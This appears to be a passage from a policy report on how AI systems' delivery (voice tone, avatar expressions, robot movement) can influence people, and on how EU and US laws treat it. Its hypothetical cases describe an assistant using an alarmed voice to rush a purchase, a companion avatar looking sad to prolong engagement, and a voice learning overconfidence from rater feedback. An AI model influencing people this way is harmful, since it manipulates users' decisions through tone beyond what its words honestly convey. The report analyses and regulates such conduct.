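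A motion log can store a robot's position, the direction of its head and the angle of each joint many times a second. If the audio is synchronized with the log, a reviewer could see that the robot leaned forward just before it asked for money. The reviewer would also need video to judge whether the movement looked friendly or threatening. The log may cover only the robot's own body, in which case researchers would have to track the person separately to measure the distance between them.

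For mimicry, researchers should confirm from the logs that the avatar's movements matched the user's after the intended delay, and that they did not match in the control group. Requiring people to notice the difference makes little sense, since the copying is supposed to go unnoticed.

Developers may want automated judges to review video as well. They could audit such a judge as Miller and colleagues audited judges of speech. For example, they could show it the same spoken answer with a nod and with a shake of the head, and check that its verdict changes when it should. They should also include pairs with no meaningful difference, to see whether the judge reports one anyway.

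Robots are harder to test than voices because each participant has to meet the robot. An experiment with 22 people per group, like the one with the table, has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 22 points on the 100-point scale. Detecting a 2-point difference would again take 4,900 people. At 20 minutes per person, one robot working eight hours a day would need about 204 days. Avatars are much easier to test because thousands of people can watch them at home, but this doesn't work for tests of distance.

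## What the law covers

The main AI and consumer laws in the EU and the United States set no specific limits on how an AI system may sound or move. General bans on manipulation and deception can still apply to delivery. But the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only when significant harm is likely, and US state laws on companion chatbots mostly concern what a chatbot says.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach delivery? |
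|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU rules on emotion recognition | Partly in force | They cover how a system reads the user, not how it speaks |
| EU duty to disclose AI | In force since August | Mainly the delivery of the disclosure itself |
| EU law on unfair commercial practices | In force | Yes, when businesses deal with consumers |
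| US federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | In force | Yes, in principle |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Mostly content |
| New York's chatbot law for minors | From 1 January 2027 | Possibly, if a chatbot seems human |

### The EU ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. An amending law published in July 2026 added two more prohibitions to Article 5 but left this one in force (the law is summarised in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

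The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

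*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how authorities should apply each condition, though they don't bind the courts. Their examples of subliminal techniques include messages played too quietly to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, and images that flash past too quickly to register. Background audio or images that make users anxious can be manipulative, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam is deceptive. These examples cover hidden or faked sound more clearly than an ordinary sentence spoken too confidently.

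The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback. A system whose voice came to sound overconfident because raters liked it could therefore fall under the ban. But the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, and it isn't obvious how an authority would tell incidental manipulation from a learned technique.

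The effect on behaviour must be more than minor. Authorities can act before it happens, but they need a plausible causal link between the technique and the decision. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. The Act sets no percentage, so it is unclear whether a tone that changes five choices in a hundred would be enough.

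In most cases involving delivery, significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be significant. A voice that led a million people to overpay by €2 each would probably not breach the ban, even though they would lose €2 million in total.

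### An urgent voice and a sad face

Suppose an AI assistant phones a man about home insurance and tells him, truthfully, that the price will rise at midnight. It speaks fast and sounds alarmed, although he has six hours to decide. A transcript would show the lie if the assistant had invented the deadline, but it would not show the tone, which is the only misleading part of this call.

The alarmed tone might count as a manipulative technique, since it works much like background audio that makes people anxious. But *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Even if the tone did impair the man's judgement, paying €40 too much for insurance is unlikely to be significant harm, whereas losing his savings in an unsuitable investment would be.

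The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the insurance call better. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require significant harm. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A regulator could argue that stating a true deadline in an alarmed voice misleads in this way. But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it would not apply to a political campaign's AI calling voters.

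Suppose a woman says goodnight to a companion avatar, and it answers, "Goodnight, talk to you tomorrow", but looks sad. That expression could appear in either of two apps the Commission gives as examples. One is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially causing harms as serious as suicidal behaviour. The other also has a human-like design and uses emotion technology to keep people engaged, but it is outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

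The avatar's legality therefore depends on its effect, which would be hard to prove. One sad look might keep the woman talking for ten more minutes, and any harm would build up over months. An authority would need evidence that the avatar's expressions contributed to the harm, not only its words or her loneliness. It could not assume this, because Fang and colleagues' four-week trial found no more dependence with an engaging voice than with a neutral one. The developer's records might help, for example if they showed that it had tested the sad face and found that people stayed longer.

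The law is stricter if the user is a child. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must still show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, but it does not have to show that the system impaired the child's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children. A lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban, because the Commission does not treat loneliness as a social or economic situation.

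### When people notice the influence

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation, which is usually covert, from lawful persuasion, in which people know about the attempt and can choose freely. It adds, following Recital 29, that the ban can also protect people who are aware of an influence but can't control or resist it.

A persuasive tone may fit neither description. In Van Zant and Berger's experiments, the tone still worked when many listeners noticed it. But it changed few people's choices, so it would be an exaggeration to say listeners couldn't resist it.

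A customer may be aware that a voice is urgent but not that the urgency has changed her decision. She can't find out by reflecting, because she never hears the same offer in a calm voice. If a company announced that its assistant uses a persuasive voice, the influence would be open but not necessarily weaker.

For many kinds of delivery, a more useful test would be whether the tone misrepresents something. An authority could compare how sure an assistant sounds with how often it is right, regardless of what its listeners noticed. This would help less with the sad avatar, because an authority has no similar way to check its expression.

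### Reading the user's emotions

The AI Act also regulates systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that such data includes voice, gait and eye movements. Employers and schools may not use these systems except for medical or safety reasons, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

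Most other uses of emotion recognition are high-risk, so they carry duties that include risk management and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2026, but Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* gives a new date of 2 December 2027. Since August 2026, however, businesses have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) give the example of a call centre that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. Software counts as emotion recognition if it infers from the sound of a voice that someone is angry, but not if it only detects a raised voice or a whisper. AI companions may also count if their developers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

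This distinction is hard to apply to a speech-to-speech model, which may answer an angry user more gently without producing the label "angry". The definition depends on a system's purpose, so a developer that advertises its assistant's empathy might have to comply, while a developer with a similar model and vaguer advertising might not.

These rules cover what a system infers about the user, not how it speaks. They don't cover an assistant that uses the same urgent voice with every customer without inferring anyone's emotions. Combining emotion inference with influence can be more serious. For example, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices classify it as manipulation when an advertiser secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

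### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to voice assistants, avatars, humanoid robots and robotic pets. A human-sounding voice makes it harder for a provider to argue that its system is obviously an AI.

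The disclosure itself must be clear and distinguishable, so its delivery matters. The Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start of a call and does not accept a special tone alone. A company whose assistant mumbled or rushed the words "I'm an AI" would risk breaking the rule, even though the words would appear in the transcript. The Commission also expects reminders in riskier situations, such as conversations with AI companions that users may become attached to.

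Disclosure protects people against impersonation, but it doesn't help them judge whether a confident answer is well supported or understand why an avatar looks sad. It doesn't remove an AI's influence either. The AI phone calls about defence and aid changed participants' opinions even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

### Consumer protection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

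Neither test depends on the words alone, and the Federal Trade Commission has used its powers against websites whose design makes subscriptions hard to cancel. The commission could argue that an assured voice misleads customers about an unreliable product. An unfairness case against the urgent insurance call would be harder, because the company would reply that the man could have hung up. Under US law, a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury, so the unfairness test is better suited than the AI Act to small effects that reach many people.

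California's privacy law has a narrower rule on dark patterns. It defines them as user interfaces that substantially impair people's autonomy or choice, and agreement obtained through one does not count as consent. A voice could plausibly be part of such an interface. But the rule concerns consent to uses of personal data, not decisions to buy insurance or stay up talking to an avatar.

States can also enforce their own consumer laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. In such a case, a court could examine a product's voice as well as its words, if someone had kept recordings.

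### State laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that the laws mostly deal with disclosure, protection of minors, responses to crises, and chatbots that falsely claim to offer licensed professional services. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

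Under California's SB 243, the way a product delivers its words can affect whether the law covers it. The definition of a companion chatbot, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, refers to human-like responses and "anthropomorphic" features. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* exempts stand-alone voice assistants unless they sustain a relationship with the user or produce outputs likely to elicit an emotional response. A smart speaker whose voice is moving enough might therefore lose its exemption. Its maker would then have duties on matters such as disclosure and self-harm, but none that specifically limited how moving the voice could be.

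An earlier version of California's SB 243 came closer to regulating delivery. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) shows that in July the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against strategies that manipulate users emotionally to keep them engaged. That requirement could have covered the sad avatar. By September, the Legislature instead described duties to disclose that a chatbot is artificial and to protect minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the law also exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not help a customer rushed by one.

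New York went further for minors in October 2026 by banning a dozen categories of unsafe chatbot features. These include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations with children, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The first ban could apply to delivery, since a voice that sighs or takes audible breaths might help a chatbot pass as human. The other two mainly cover content.

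Levy reports that California also passed rules in September requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. For a voice product, the audit would cover delivery only if the auditor listened to conversations.

### Should there be specific rules for delivery?

*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) proposes rewording Article 5 to protect people better. Lawmakers could also regulate delivery more directly by requiring companies to keep audio, limiting how systems adapt their tone, or requiring independent tests.

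An audio log would help someone who complained about a call. Without one, an authority would have the transcript of the insurance offer but only the man's word that the assistant had sounded alarmed. The main objection is privacy. Lawmakers could limit the problem by requiring companies to keep only the assistant's side of calls about products such as loans or medicines, and only for a few months. For an avatar or robot, the log would also have to record its expressions or movements.

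Limits on adaptive tone could stop a company from exploiting what it hears. If a widow sounds lonely, a sales assistant shouldn't become more affectionate to sell her a more expensive funeral plan. But a ban on "excessive warmth" would be too vague to follow, since the same tone may comfort one person and irritate another. It could also lead developers to make every voice flat, which would make assistants worse at calming a frightened caller or reading a story to a child. A narrower rule could forbid companies to use signs of distress or hesitation to increase sales, but still let them respond to those signs with help. To enforce it, the authority would need to examine the system's instructions and training goals as well as its voice.

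Independent tests of the delivery effect avoid the need to define an acceptable tone. Independence matters because companies have little reason to publish their own bad results. The tests are expensive, since detecting small effects requires thousands of participants, and a result may not apply to the next version of the model. Requiring them would make most sense for widely used products that give medical or financial advice.

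There is also a case for adding no rules yet. Consumer law can already apply to a misleading voice, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states in 2026. More duties could burden small developers without making anyone safer, particularly when many of the measured effects are small. These objections are stronger against limiting tone than against requiring tests, because without tests authorities will often be unable to show that a voice has harmed anyone.
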